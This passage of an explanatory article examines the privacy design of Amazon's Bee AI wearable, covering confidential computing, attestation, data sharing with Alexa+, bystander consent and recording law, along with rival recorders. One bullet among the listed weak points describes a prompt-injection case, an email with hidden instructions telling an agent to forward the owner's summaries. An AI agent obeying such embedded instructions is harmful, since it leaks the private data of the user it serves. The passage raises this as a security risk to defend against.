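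Bee's engineers can't approve their own software. Korshakov says that at least one separate Amazon team manages the log and holds the signing keys, and that senior employees have to agree to any change. To read a customer's conversations, a Bee engineer would have to write a version of the software that copied them out, get it approved by people in another part of Amazon, and leave its fingerprint in a public log. Korshakov calls getting such a change through "virtually impossible" at a company of Amazon's size. That may be a slight overstatement, but it would certainly be much harder than opening a customer's file.

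The approval process is slow, so Bee has split it in two. The first part covers a base image, which contains the basic software and the tools that take the fingerprints. The second covers a manifest, which lists what a particular server will run on top of that image. Both go through the log, but Korshakov doesn't make clear how much outside approval each new manifest needs. If Bee's own team can approve manifests quickly, the separate team's control is weaker than it first appears.

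### Why the servers need the key at all

Suppose the friend from the café emails on Wednesday to move Thursday's dinner to eight, while the wearer's phone is switched off. To notice the clash, Bee's software has to read both the email and the stored summary that mentions seven o'clock, which it can't do if the only key is on the phone.

The phone therefore shares the key temporarily with a server, which copies it to a limited set of other servers inside the protected area. Each must delete the key from memory after seven days. Bee considered 24 hours too short because a customer might not open the phone for a day, and the software would then miss something. The phone presumably renews the servers' access whenever it reconnects. If so, the servers hold a regular user's key practically all the time, and the seven-day limit mainly protects people who have stopped using Bee.

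The AI models also run inside the protected area, on machines that never receive the key. Those machines do receive readable text, because a model can't summarize encrypted text. But someone who broke into one would probably see only the conversations passing through it, and couldn't unlock a customer's whole history.

Bee's design differs from end-to-end encryption between two phones, as in Signal or WhatsApp, where the server passes along an encrypted message and never has the key. Even a dishonest operator who replaced all the software on that server couldn't read the message. Bee's server has to read the conversation to process it, so the owner's privacy depends on the server's software, its hardware and the people who approve changes.

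Amazon already offers optional end-to-end encryption on its Ring security cameras. According to Amazon, only a phone the customer has enrolled can then decrypt the video. Ring's servers can't analyse the encrypted footage, so customers who turn the option on lose features such as person detection. With the same encryption, Bee would lose nearly all its features unless the phone did the processing, which would drain the phone's battery.

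### What the design leaves open

Korshakov didn't present the system as perfect, and conceded that software has bugs. It has several possible weak points:

- Attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it is free of mistakes. Bee wrote only about 20,000 lines of its own security code, which is few enough for auditors to read closely. The operating system and AI software around that code are far larger.
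- An AI agent can misuse access it is supposed to have. If a linked mailbox received an email with hidden instructions to forward the owner's summaries, an agent might obey, and the server would still pass attestation. Korshakov's answer is to confine each agent to a sandbox, a closed environment in which it can do little harm.
- Hardware can fail to keep its secrets. In 2025, academic researchers showed that equipment costing less than $1,000, attached to a server's memory, could extract keys from protected areas on Intel and AMD processors. Such an attack requires physical access, which Amazon has to its own data centres.
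- Someone who controls the owner's phone can probably read everything in the Bee app, and may be able to take the key.
- Encryption hides what people said but not necessarily when they said it. In its general privacy notice, Amazon lists records of when a device is in use among the information it collects. A record of Bee's microphone going on at 2 a.m. could be revealing without a word of transcript.

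The hardware risk is more serious for Bee than for a company that only rents servers from Amazon. AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance attestation* describes a method for the kind of server Bee uses, based on a security module in Amazon's Nitro system. Korshakov doesn't say whether Bee uses that method or one in which a chip maker such as AMD signs the attestation report. If Bee uses Amazon's method, customers who want proof that Amazon can't read their conversations have to accept a report signed by Amazon's hardware.

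Unmitigated Risk (2026), a security blog, supports confidential computing and praises Signal's use of it, but writes more broadly that the technology's record of vulnerabilities "grows every year". That is a good reason to treat Bee's protection as something Amazon has to keep repairing.

The Bee app is a less obvious problem. Bee writes the phone app that decides which servers to trust, so an update could skip the check or send the key somewhere else. Korshakov says the separate team's signing keys are built into the app, but doesn't say whether that team also has to approve the app. If it doesn't, changing the app may be the easiest way around the servers' protection.

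If the key exists only on the phone, an owner who loses or breaks the phone could lose months of memories. If a simple login on a new phone restores everything, a usable copy of the key must have been stored elsewhere. An encrypted phone backup would be a reasonable place for it, while Bee's servers would be more worrying. Korshakov didn't cover recovery, and owners may want to ask about it before they depend on Bee.

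### What outsiders can check

Anyone can search Sigstore for the fingerprint of Bee's software, but a fingerprint doesn't reveal what the software does. A version that protected every conversation and one that copied them all to another server would both appear as meaningless strings of characters. To tell them apart, an outsider needs the software itself or a trustworthy report from someone who has examined it.

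Bee gives that access to auditors. According to Korshakov, it works with security firms outside Amazon and can give them any version it has deployed, so they can trace a mistake afterwards. But the full audit material isn't public, so customers can't see which parts the auditors examined, what they found or whether Bee fixed it.

Korshakov promised to publish the details of the protocol "at some point", but Bee didn't appear to have done so as of early December 2026. Its newer public pages cover features, prices and tools for programmers, with little about security beyond short assurances. Publishing a summary of the auditors' findings would help, and publishing the software images would help more.

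Other companies have published more. 1Password describes how it signs each release, records it in Sigstore and ties the record to the fingerprint that the hardware reports. Unmitigated Risk notes that Apple puts every production version of Private Cloud Compute, its system for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone, in a public log. Apple also lets researchers inspect the software. Apple has an easier task because its servers discard a user's data after answering each request, while Bee has to keep a memory for months or years.

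Publishing more might help Amazon sell the devices. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* found in an experiment with more than 800 non-experts that greater transparency made them more comfortable sharing personal data. It also found misconceptions about what transparency meant. A customer who hears "public log" could easily assume that independent experts have read the code behind every entry.

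### What leaves when an owner links Alexa+ or Amazon.com

Suppose the friend at the café also mentioned a divorce, and the wearer said they were out of dish soap. The transcript contains all of it. The summary probably mentions the dinner and the divorce, and the to-do list contains the dinner.

If the wearer links Amazon.com, a mention of soap has to leave the protected area so that the store can find a product. If the wearer links Alexa+, Amazon says the assistant can provide access to summaries, insights and to-dos. Details of a divorce can then leave in a summary, even if the wearer only wanted to hear about dinner. Amazon doesn't list transcripts, so the full conversation may stay in the protected area.

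What Amazon can read depends largely on when Bee's summaries reach Alexa+. Alexa+ might fetch a summary only when the owner asks for one, or Bee might send every summary in advance. Amazon hasn't said which, but its link with the Oura health ring suggests that copying in advance is possible. According to Amazon's *Manage Your Oura Experience on Alexa+*, Oura shares sleep, heart rate and other measurements once a customer links the accounts, and Amazon stores them in its cloud. If Bee's link works the same way, Amazon could hold copies of summaries that the owner never asked Alexa to read.

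Amazon describes the stored Oura data as encrypted. That probably means Amazon encrypts the data and also has the key, which protects it from outside thieves but not from Amazon. Buyers who see "encrypted" in a product description should check who has the key.

Owners can make other connections as well, and each sends text to a different place:

| Connection | Readable text that leaves the protected area | Rules that then apply |
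|---|---|---|
| None | None, if the design works | Amazon's privacy notice, for account and usage records |
| Alexa+ | Summaries, insights and to-dos | Amazon's privacy notice |
| Amazon.com | Products mentioned, possibly with some context | Amazon's privacy notice |
| Gmail or Google Calendar | Email drafts and invitations | Google's terms |
| An outside AI assistant, such as Claude | Whatever it requests, including transcripts and facts | That company's terms |

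Bee used to have its own privacy notice, last updated in September 2025. Its website now directs customers to Amazon's general notice of June 30, 2026, which allows Amazon to use personal information for recommendations and interest-based advertising, and to "develop or deploy our generative AI models". The notice also lists "information about internet-connected devices and services linked with Alexa" among the data Amazon receives. Amazon may have stricter internal rules for Bee summaries, but it hasn't published any.

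The general notice presumably also covers Bee owners who link nothing. For these owners, encryption prevents Amazon from doing most of what the notice would allow. Once an owner links something, only Amazon's own policies prevent it.

Bee's advertised promise still has some legal force because the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive customers. People who used Bee before the change may have a little more protection. In the notice, Amazon promises not to make its practices materially less protective of information it has already collected unless the affected customers consent. It also says that when it buys a business, customer information remains subject to the promises in any earlier privacy notice.

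Linking also affects what Amazon could hand to a court. The notice allows Amazon to release personal information to comply with the law. For an unlinked account, Amazon should be able to hand over only encrypted conversations and usage records, unless a court ordered it to change the software. For a linked account, it could also hand over any summary stored with Alexa+, which would be readable.

If text has already been sent, customers can remove recommendations in the store and use Amazon's privacy request page to ask the company to delete personal information.

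*Amazon's new Bee AI devices have a bystander problem* (Bishop, 2026) reports a former AWS security engineer's broader complaint that Bee's safeguards protect only the wearer.

### Amazon's record with Alexa and Ring

In 2023, the FTC accused Amazon of keeping children's Alexa voice recordings for too long and of failing to delete all the transcripts when parents asked. Amazon disputed the claims but settled for $25 million (ConductAtlas, *Amazon Privacy Notice*, 2026). The settlement required Amazon to delete some of the children's data and restricted how it could use such data to improve its products.

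That case is a reason to be cautious about Bee's deletion promises, because Amazon allegedly failed to delete the kind of text that Bee keeps. A summary left in Alexa+ could do more harm than a leftover encrypted transcript, which does little harm if its key no longer exists.

In the other case that year, Amazon paid $5.8 million to settle FTC claims that poor privacy and security at Ring had let employees spy on customers through their cameras, according to Mozilla Foundation's *Amazon Echo Studio*. The FTC alleged that in 2017, before Amazon bought Ring, one employee had watched thousands of videos from cameras in places such as bedrooms and bathrooms. The money went towards refunds, and Ring also had to delete some material and set up a stricter privacy programme.

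The Ring case is the best argument for Bee's design. Ring's staff could open customers' videos, so privacy depended on every employee behaving well. Bee has tried to make its staff unable to read customers' conversations, which is much better than relying on a rule against it.

The third episode shows how Amazon can change a product after people have bought it. Some Echo speakers had a setting that processed spoken requests on the device and sent Amazon only the text. On March 28, 2025, Amazon withdrew the setting, and the speakers began sending the recordings to its cloud whether or not their owners wanted this, FindLaw reported. Amazon made the change to benefit Alexa+. It affected what people said after the wake word, as Echo devices aren't designed to record every conversation, according to Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*. Few customers had used the setting, but those who did lost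 a protection they may have bought the speaker for.

Bee could come under similar pressure if Amazon's best new AI models run outside its protected area. Using them would mean either sending conversations out of that area or bringing the models into it. People who check the public log would see a change to the server software, but most customers will never check it. Before any such change, Bee owners would need a clear notice in the app and a chance to export and delete their data.

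### How Plaud, Omi and Meta handle the same kind of data

Plaud gives owners more control over where recordings are stored, but less documented protection against access by the company. Plaud said in 2025 that recordings stayed on the recorder and the phone unless the owner turned on cloud storage. Transcription still required sending the audio to Plaud's servers, and the summaries used models from outside companies such as OpenAI. Plaud also advertised security certifications, including SOC 2 and ISO 27001. These mean that an auditor has checked how a company controls access to data, but the company may still be able to read it.

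A Plaud owner who records a sensitive meeting and never transcribes it may have more privacy than a Bee owner, because the audio can stay on the Plaud owner's devices. Once the Plaud owner asks for a transcript, Bee's design seems to protect privacy better.

Omi's code is open, but in 2025 the standard version relied on outside companies for speech recognition and language models. An owner who ran the software and suitable models on a home computer would have the most convincing protection against the maker of any of these devices, but would also have to handle security updates and backups. Customers of Omi's standard service don't get this protection, because they can't tell from the published code which version is running on Omi's servers. Attestation is designed to prove which version is running, so combining Omi's open code with Bee's server checks would be better than either alone.

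Meta's documented practices are the least reassuring. It keeps voice recordings from its AI glasses by default, and in 2025 it announced that it would use people's conversations with its AI to personalize advertising in most countries. It is unclear whether that includes notes from the Muse Charm. Meta also has a more private system, WhatsApp's Private Processing, which it announced in 2025 and which uses confidential computing to summarize messages without letting Meta read them. If Meta used that system for the Charm's meeting notes and published the software for inspection, Bee would lose much of its privacy advantage.

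## Consent of the people being recorded

Bee's encryption may keep Amazon from reading what the friend at the café says about a divorce, but the friend still may not know that the wristband is recording. According to Bishop, Jeff Williams, the former AWS security engineer who criticized Bee's safeguards the day after the launch, said that its consent prompt and indicator light alert the wearer but not the other people in the conversation.

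In response, Amazon cited safeguards such as automatic shut-off and reminders to ask permission. Williams's argument is stronger. A reminder protects the friend only if the wearer acts on it, and the shut-off does nothing while people are talking. Other people can notice the light for themselves, but it is easy to miss.

A bystander here is anyone other than the device's owner whose speech it captures. The word is slightly misleading, because it covers a friend talking with the owner as well as strangers at the next table.

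### On a call, at dinner and at a shop counter

The person at the other end of a phone call can't see the light, so Amazon's reminder to ask for consent is the only safeguard that matters. Owners can presumably dismiss it and carry on without asking, since the software has no obvious way to check. Similarly, the partner who broke up with a Fortune reporter by phone couldn't see the reporter's Friend pendant.

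The iPhone's built-in call recording plays an announcement that everyone on the line can hear. Amazon hasn't described anything similar for the Eclipse.

Consent is harder to manage at a dinner with friends. Amazon's description of the prompt refers to "call participants", so it is unclear whether a Frontier wearer sees the prompt before talking in person. Even if the wearer asks and three guests agree at seven o'clock, a fourth may arrive at eight and not be told about the wristband. By dessert, the first three will probably have forgotten it, and the conversation may be more personal than they expected when they agreed.

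The Frontier's shut-off probably won't help the late guest, because it waits for silence. It mainly limits how long a forgotten Frontier listens to an empty room. BGR found it unclear whether the Pioneer would stop if it kept picking up voices around its owner.

Hardly anyone will ask a cashier for permission to record. Buying a coffee may take 20 seconds, and explaining an AI wristband would take longer while other customers wait. A cashier who objected couldn't walk away and might worry about offending the customer. Siegler, whose Bee summarized a conversation with a hotel bartender, doesn't mention asking the bartender for permission.

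Someone who records one meeting a week has to ask for consent 52 times a year, while a Frontier wearer who has six conversations a day would have to ask about 2,190 times. Few people will ask that often, even if the app keeps reminding them.

SiliconANGLE reported in July 2025 that Bee planned to record only the voices of people who had consented. That would be much better than a prompt, but the software would have to process a voice before it could tell whether the speaker had agreed. It might also need to store a voice pattern for everyone who had agreed.

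On the Pioneer's sales page, Bee also promises future settings for topics the device should never process and places where it should pause. The location setting could pause the device in a clinic or school without its owner having to remember. It is unclear whether the Frontier has either setting.

### What people can learn from a light

In mid-2025, the Pioneer's light glowed red when the owner muted the device and stayed dark while it recorded, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Amazon acquires a wearable company whose product is always listening*. If so, the light was misleading, because anyone who saw no light would reasonably have assumed that the device was off.

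Bee's later descriptions reverse this. According to Bee's support guide *Pioneer Hardware Interactions*, the light turns on when the device is listening and off when it isn't. By January 2026, Amazon was describing a green light that showed when the Pioneer was recording. If the light's behavior changed, it did so well before the Frontier, which also lights up when its microphone is on. But Recording Law's online legal guide *Wearable Recording Devices at Work* still describes the red light, so an employee who looked up a colleague's Bee could check for the wrong signal.

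Light colours also vary between makers. On Vibe's Dot recorder, solid red means recording, while green means charging or fully charged. On a Fieldy recorder, steady white means it is working, blinking white can mean it is muted, and red means the battery is nearly empty. Users can also turn off the Fieldy's white light during normal recording. The augmented reality industry has discussed a common approach, for instance in AWE's *Evolving Bystander Signaling Norms and Industry Standards in the Era of AI* (2025), but bystanders can't yet rely on one colour to mean recording.

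With some of Bee's rivals, people may notice the owner's behaviour more easily than any light. A dash in the table means that no light was confirmed as of December 2026.

| Device | Light while capturing speech | What else people nearby may notice |
|---|---|---|
| Bee Pioneer, mid-2025 | Reportedly none | Owner presses a button |
| Bee Pioneer, by January 2026 | Green | Owner presses a button |
| Bee Frontier | On, colour not given | Owner presses a button |
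| Bee Eclipse (not yet shipping) | On, colour not given | A card on the phone |
| Plaud Note and Note Pro | — | A card on the phone |
| Plaud NotePin | — | A capsule on the owner's clothes |
| Pocket | — | A recorder on the phone |
| Omi | — | A small wearable |
| Friend | — | A pendant |
| Muse Charm | — | Owner takes it out and unlocks it |
| Stream | — | Owner speaks into a ring |

People can miss even a clear signal. In a 2015 experiment with laptop webcams, Rebecca Portnoff and colleagues found that 45% of participants noticed the webcam's light while working on the computer, but only 5% noticed it while doing a task on paper in front of the same screen. Those participants were facing the light, whereas a Frontier's light may be under a sleeve or turned away from the person being recorded. BGR thought the Pioneer's light wasn't immediately visible on a wrist. The Eclipse's light is presumably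 underneath the phone when it lies face up on a table.

Liou's *How to Ask for Consent and Let Others Know You Are Recording* told customers of Limitless, the pendant maker that Meta bought, to keep the pendant's white light facing outwards but still get consent from everyone before recording them.

Takhshid (2024), in *Wearable AI, Bystander Notice, and the Question of Privacy Frictions*, argues that the law should require "privacy frictions", features that give bystanders notice and a chance to consent even though they make the device less convenient. Bee could add one by playing a sound whenever capture starts, similar to the beep a Pioneer owner's phone already makes when the owner holds down the button to ask a question. Bystanders would hear it without having to look at the wearer's wrist. Some customers would find the sound embarrassing and buy another device, which is a good reason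 to apply the rule to every maker.

### How people react to wearable recorders

There is little direct evidence on how bystanders react to audio-only devices such as Bee. The best-known bystander study, by Tamara Denning and colleagues, dates from 2014 and concerns augmented reality glasses. The researchers held 12 sessions in cafés and interviewed 31 people who had been near someone wearing a mock-up of the glasses. Most reactions were indifferent or negative. Participants were interested in being asked for permission and in devices that could block recording.

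That is a small sample, and people may feel differently about a camera than about a microphone. Recent criticism has also focused on cameras. The University of Oxford's *Meta glasses privacy protections neglect those being watched* (2026) describes people secretly filming women in public and posting the videos online, where they attract misogynistic comments. The women can protect themselves only if they notice a small flashing light.

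*Smart glasses and privacy*, a review by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, includes an allegation that a woman changed her clothes in front of smart glasses somebody had left on a bedside table, without knowing that they had a camera. The glasses were working normally. Bee has no camera, but a Frontier on the same table could pick up a private conversation just as easily, and many people wouldn't recognize a screenless wristband as a microphone.

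Amazon could test its safeguards fairly cheaply by asking volunteers to have coffee with someone wearing a Frontier, then asking them whether they had noticed the light and whether they minded being recorded. It hasn't published results from any such test.

### Where everyone has to agree

In the United States, where Amazon sells the Frontier, the rules on recording depend on the state as well as on federal law.

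Under the federal one-party rule, someone may record a conversation if they take part in it or if one participant consents, unless they record it in order to commit a crime or another legal wrong. The wearer at the café is a participant, so their own consent is enough.

The one-party rule doesn't cover recording a couple at the next table, because the wearer isn't part of their conversation. The wearer is probably still within federal law, which prohibits only deliberate interception of speech that people justifiably expect not to be intercepted. A loud conversation in a café is unlikely to qualify. Someone who left a Frontier running in a meeting room and walked out, hoping to learn what colleagues said next, could face serious legal consequences.

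Eleven states require everyone in a conversation to agree to being recorded, according to *Recording laws and consent*, a guide from the note-taking app maker Hedy. They include California, Florida, Illinois, Pennsylvania and Washington. Counts differ because some states have separate rules for calls and in-person conversations.

California's main rule covers "confidential" conversations. In *Flanagan v. Flanagan* (2002), the state's Supreme Court decided that a conversation is confidential if a participant reasonably expects that nobody is overhearing or recording it. Breaking the rule is a crime, and each victim can also sue for at least $5,000, so three dinner guests could together claim at least $15,000 from the wristband's owner.

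The rule works out differently in the three situations:

- Calls need the most care. California has a separate rule for calls involving mobile phones, which applies even if the conversation isn't confidential. In *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), the state's Supreme Court also applied California law to calls that a company's staff in Georgia had recorded with customers in California. An Eclipse owner in Georgia who calls a friend in Los Angeles should therefore ask first.
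- Dinner at home is almost certainly confidential. Dinner in a crowded restaurant is less clearly so, because the waiter and the next table can overhear.
- Talk at a shop counter usually isn't confidential, though it can be.

InStore.ai treats that last question as settled. In *Recording conversations in two-party consent states*, the company cites the US Supreme Court for the view that customers have no reasonable expectation of privacy at a shop register. InStore.ai sells systems that record conversations there, so it has an obvious interest in the answer. The Court's decisions on this subject mostly concern government searches, and under California law it also matters whether people expect to be recorded, not only whether they expect to be overheard. The company's view is probably right for a customer ordering coffee, but wrong for one who quietly asks a pharmacist about a prescription.

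Massachusetts is stricter about shops because its law forbids secret recording whether or not the conversation is private. In *Commonwealth v. Hyde* (2001), the state's highest court upheld the conviction of a driver who had secretly recorded police officers during a traffic stop. A visible light could matter a lot there if the other person knows what it means.

Consent is fairly easy to obtain in Washington. One participant can announce to everyone, in any reasonably effective way, that the recording is about to start. The recording has to include the announcement, so a Bee owner in Seattle should start recording before making it. Without a transcript, an owner on Bee's free plan might later have trouble proving that they made the announcement.

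Siegler wondered whether it was legal to record the bartender's side of the hotel dispute, and thought it depended on the state. In a California civil case, a court generally can't accept evidence from an illegal recording, so an owner who hadn't asked permission might be unable to use the summary to support their claim.

### Whether deleting the audio makes a legal difference

Bee deletes its audio, but this gives an owner only a weak defence against a claim of illegal recording in most places, because many of the laws apply even if nobody keeps the recording.

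Congress defined interception as acquiring the contents of a communication with a device. It defined contents to include any information about the communication's substance or meaning. A transcript fits that easily, and a summary does too. Several states that require everyone's agreement use similarly broad wording:

- Florida's definition of interception is nearly the same as the federal one.
- Illinois forbids people to secretly transmit a private conversation as well as to record it. Bee apparently sends audio to its servers.
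- Oregon forbids people to "obtain" any part of a conversation in person with a device unless they have specifically informed everyone taking part, with some exceptions.

California's law leaves more room for argument. Its main rule forbids using an "electronic amplifying or recording device" to eavesdrop on or record a confidential conversation. An owner could compare Bee's transcript to handwritten notes, since nobody needs permission to write down later what a friend said.

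Bee's servers are much more like the listener in *Ribas v. Clark* (1985) than like a friend with a notebook. In that case, which involved a different section of the same privacy law, one person on a call let somebody else listen in on an extension phone. The state's Supreme Court distinguished between repeating a conversation afterwards and sharing it live with a listener the other person doesn't know about, and it included mechanical devices among such listeners. A court might still see Bee differently, but owners would be unwise to count on that.

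People in the industry don't treat deleting audio as a substitute for consent either. Hedy's app also keeps no audio by default, but the company advises users to tell everyone and get their agreement before starting. Korshakov accepts that capturing speech all day is a privacy problem even if nobody keeps the audio.

Deleting the audio can even work against the friend at the café. Suppose a transcription error leads to a summary saying that the friend agreed to lend the wearer money. The friend has no audio to disprove it, and can't see or correct the summary without the wearer's help. With Bee Pro, the summary can stay in the wearer's account for years.

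### Voiceprints in Illinois

A voiceprint is a set of measurements of a voice that can identify the speaker. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires a company to inform people in writing and get a written release from them before it collects their voiceprints. Spoken consent is therefore not enough, though it satisfies most recording laws. People can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it acted intentionally or recklessly.

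Whether Bee collects voiceprints from bystanders depends on how it labels speakers. Software may need only temporary measurements to tell two voices apart during one conversation, and these may or may not legally count as voiceprints. It would normally need to store a voice pattern to recognize a wearer's spouse by voice alone the next day. Bee may not need a stored pattern if it identifies people from names mentioned in the conversation, as it possibly did with Siegler's family.

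The September 2025 Bee privacy notice that BGR examined listed voice patterns among the data Bee could collect. That may refer only to the owner's voice training. Amazon would help people in Illinois by explaining whether Bee stores anyone else's voice patterns, and for how long.

The law can apply to brief exchanges with businesses too. In 2022, a federal judge in Illinois let a customer pursue a voiceprint claim against McDonald's over an automated drive-through. Companies have been able to accept electronic signatures since 2024, so Bee could in principle let a friend sign a release on a phone. That is practical for a spouse or a regular colleague, but not for someone the user speaks to briefly, such as a bartender.

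### Lawsuits and bans

The closest court cases concern software that joins online meetings. In August 2025, Justin Brewer sued Otter.ai in a federal court in California over its note-taking assistant. Brewer had no Otter account but had taken part in a meeting with someone who did. He alleges that Otter recorded people like him without proper consent and used their conversations to train its software. Others filed similar suits, which the court combined with Brewer's.

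In December 2025, Katelin Cruz brought an Illinois voiceprint claim against another meeting assistant, Fireflies.AI. She too had attended a meeting without an account. Both plaintiffs were in much the same position as the friend at the café. Neither case had a confirmed final ruling as of early December 2026.

*Ambriz v. Google* (2025) suggests that it could matter whether Amazon is able to use the conversations Bee records for itself. In that case, callers to companies such as Verizon complained that Google's AI had listened to and transcribed their calls. The judge let the case continue because Google was allegedly capable of using the calls for its own purposes, whether or not it did so. If Bee's encryption works as Amazon describes, Amazon has a good argument that it lacks this capability, though the argument is weaker for owners who have linked Alexa+. That argument doesn't help owners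 themselves, because they chose to capture the conversation. An owner who has seen the permission prompt would also find it hard to plead ignorance.

As of early December 2026, no state or federal ban on AI recorders in general had been confirmed, but employers, schools and courts can make their own rules. In February 2026, a Los Angeles judge ordered people to take off AI glasses during Mark Zuckerberg's testimony in a trial about social media, and threatened to hold anyone who had recorded it in contempt of court.

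US labour law protects some recordings, such as those that employees make together to document unsafe conditions, so a total workplace ban could be challenged. But the acting general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board argued in June 2025 that anyone who secretly recorded union negotiations was automatically bargaining in bad faith. Someone who wears a Frontier all day could do so by accident, by forgetting to press the button.

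### When the owner has a disability

People who find conversations hard to follow or remember probably have the most to gain from Bee. In reviews Bee chose for its home page, a customer with impaired hearing calls it one of the most helpful tools in daily life, and a customer with ADHD says it revealed patterns in how they deal with other people.

The need extends well beyond this group. In a 2003 review, Roy Kessels reported that patients immediately forget 40% to 80% of the medical information that staff give them. For someone with a memory problem, a summary of what the doctor said could prevent a serious mistake, as long as they check the doses against the prescription.

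Live captions, which many phones offer for free, are better than Bee for following a conversation as it happens. Bee is more useful afterwards, but an owner with hearing loss who wants to read exactly what somebody said has to pay for Bee Pro.

Lawmakers have long made exceptions for disabled people. Federal wiretap law exempts hearing aids and similar devices that correct hearing to no better than normal, and California has a comparable exemption. A device that shows captions for a few seconds and then deletes them could reasonably count as similar, but it is much harder to argue that for one that keeps a searchable record of everything friends said over two years.

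Disabled students have a stronger case for recording lectures. Under federal rules, a university that receives federal money can't ban tape recorders in class if the ban limits disabled students' participation. A university that banned AI recorders would probably have to make an exception for these students too.

Owners still need to ask for consent, and Amazon's reminder may work worst for those who need Bee most. Someone with a poor memory can dismiss the prompt, intending to ask in a moment, and then forget. A sound when capture starts would help them too, because the other person could raise the subject. At a medical appointment, the owner could also put a note on the desk, which a doctor could read and agree to in a few seconds.

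## Sales, takeovers and shutdowns among makers of AI recorders

A patient who relies on Bee to remember a doctor's advice needs the service to last for years. AI recorders have a mixed record of staying in service. Plaud, the market leader, says it has three million users. Meta, however, stopped selling the Limitless pendant as soon as it bought the company, and Humane's AI Pin, a more ambitious wearable, stopped working ten days after its maker announced the closure. Amazon can easily afford to keep Bee running, but in 2023 it shut down its Halo wristbands, which it could also have afforded to keep running.

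### How large Plaud has become

Plaud reached three million users by September 30, 2026, according to figures it presented in Tokyo and reported in CoRRiENTE's *AI音声デバイス「Plaud」世界累計ユーザー数が300万人を突破* (2026). The second million took about nine months and the third about five. The total is cumulative, so it includes people who have since stopped using their recorder.

The recent pace is about 200,000 new users a month, or 600,000 a quarter, which is a lot for a recorder but small next to other wearables. Companies shipped about 148 million wearables in the second quarter of 2026, according to IDC's *Worldwide Wearable Device Market, Q2 2026*, and nearly two-thirds of them were earphones and similar products. They shipped 3.5 million smart glasses alone, according to an IDC figure reported in TechNode's *Global smart eyewear shipments grow 35.3% in Q2* (2026).

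The market research firm Euromonitor ranked Plaud first in the world among AI note-taking devices by units sold in 2025. This is better evidence than a company's own count, but Plaud publishes only the ranking, not its market share or unit sales. The ranking also excludes general-purpose computing devices, so it doesn't cover people who take notes with a phone.

In June 2026, Plaud announced that its subscriptions were worth $100 million a year. Asplund's *$250M/year Granola for plumbers* had estimated Plaud's total revenue in September 2025 at an annual rate of about $250 million, half of it from subscriptions. That estimate was probably too high, because it puts subscriptions at $125 million nine months before Plaud announced $100 million, unless Plaud and Asplund counted subscriptions differently.

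The company's own figures are more consistent. Nearly half of the people who buy a Plaud recorder go on to pay for a plan, according to 霞光社's *AI录音设备，正在争夺“最懂你”的位置* (2026). If half of the two million users Plaud had in June each paid $99.99 a year for the middle plan, they would bring in almost exactly $100 million. But some customers pay $240 for unlimited transcription, so the share paying at any one time is probably below half.

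*Forget basic transcriptions* (Siddiqui, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Plaud also expects sales of $500 million in 2026. That looks ambitious. At its recent pace, Plaud would gain about two million users during the year. If each paid $159 for a device, they would bring in about $325 million, and subscriptions would raise the total to roughly $425 million, before retailers take their share. Plaud would need a very good holiday season or more sales of its expensive products to make up the difference.

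Bee can't be placed on this scale because, as of early December 2026, it had no confirmed sales figure, store ranking or review count. Pocket, Omi and Sandbar had no confirmed sales figures either, and the Muse Charm is too new for sales figures to mean much. Meta opened orders for it on December 1, ahead of a December 3 launch, according to a news report quoted in *Muse Charm* (Tsai, 2026).

### Why meeting notes sell

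Plaud raised more than $1.1 million on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter in less than two months, and grew by selling to people who take notes for work. Asplund describes its customers as plumbers, lawyers, doctors and others who don't spend their days in video meetings. This makes sense, because Zoom and its rivals can already transcribe video meetings, but not a plumber's conversation with a customer about a leaking boiler.

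A work recorder is also easier to justify buying. A lawyer who saves half an hour of typing a week can put a value on that time, and an employer may pay for the device. Plaud says more than 16,000 companies and organizations in Japan use its products. CoRRiENTE reports that adoption sometimes starts with one employee who buys a recorder privately and shows it to colleagues. In June 2026 Plaud began selling a service for teams, which lets an employer decide how long to keep recordings.

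Plaud first became popular in the United States, but Japan later became its largest source of subscription revenue, according to 霞光社, which attributes this to a work culture that values written records.

Plaud's hardware gives it little protection from competitors. An entrepreneur in the business told 霞光社 that a card selling for around 1,000 yuan (roughly $140) contains parts worth about 100 yuan. Chinese shopping sites already sell magnetic AI recorders for 199 yuan, or less than $30. If those costs are typical, the parts in Amazon's $74.99 Frontier probably cost no more than its price.

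In China, the most popular recorder may be the A1 from DingTalk, Alibaba's workplace app. 硅星人's *钉钉A1成了今年618爆款，AI硬件的前路更清晰了一些* (2026) ranks it first among AI recorders on three large shopping platforms during the country's June sales. The business magazine Caixin ran very similar text as sponsored content, so the ranking is best treated as the company's own claim.

Cheap copies threaten Plaud's subscriptions less, because a customer with two years of meetings in Plaud's app has a reason to stay. In August 2026 Plaud also added recording earbuds, the Plaud One, to its cards and capsules. Bonifacic (2026), in *Plaud made earbuds for people who want to record every meeting*, called them a different take on AI wearables. They suit people who take calls through earbuds, because a card that relies on vibration can't record those calls.

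None of this proves that people will pay for a record of their private lives, which is much of what Amazon hopes to sell. Plaud's customers mostly know which conversations they need and press a button when one starts. People also can't claim personal reminders, such as one about a dinner, as a business expense.

### Friend and the market for companionship

Friend tried to sell a pendant meant to keep its wearer company rather than take meeting notes. It had made $348,000 in sales by September 2025, according to Sacra's *Why Meta bought Limitless*. At $129 each, that is about 2,700 pendants. Plaud now gains more than twice that many users in a day.

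Friend then spent more than $1 million on advertisements in the New York subway, where people wrote insults about AI and loneliness on the posters. In October 2025 it shifted its focus from the pendant to a chatbot on its website. It is unclear whether Friend was still selling the pendant in December 2026, so buyers may want to check that the service it depends on still works.

People may still want AI companions. Replika, a companion app, has had more than 30 million users, by Sacra's count, and they didn't need to buy a pendant or wear it in front of other people. Friend's pendant also worked badly at times, as the Fortune reporter found after the break-up call. The safest conclusion is that companionship hasn't yet given many people a reason to buy a separate device.

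This is a lesson for Bee, because some of its customers ask it about their moods and relationships. A phone app can answer such questions too. There is a stronger case for making the Frontier a separate device, since it picks up conversations that nobody would think to type into an app.

### What happened to Limitless customers

Limitless, which made a pendant for all-day recording, was one of Bee's closest rivals. It had raised more than $33 million from investors including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to TechInformed. Meta bought the company in December 2025.

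Limitless stopped selling the pendant immediately but didn't switch off the ones people already owned. In *Limitless has been acquired by Meta*, a message to customers, chief executive Siroker promised to support them throughout 2026 and gave them the most expensive plan for free. Customers had to accept a new privacy policy and new terms. Those who didn't want to could export their data, delete it, or both.

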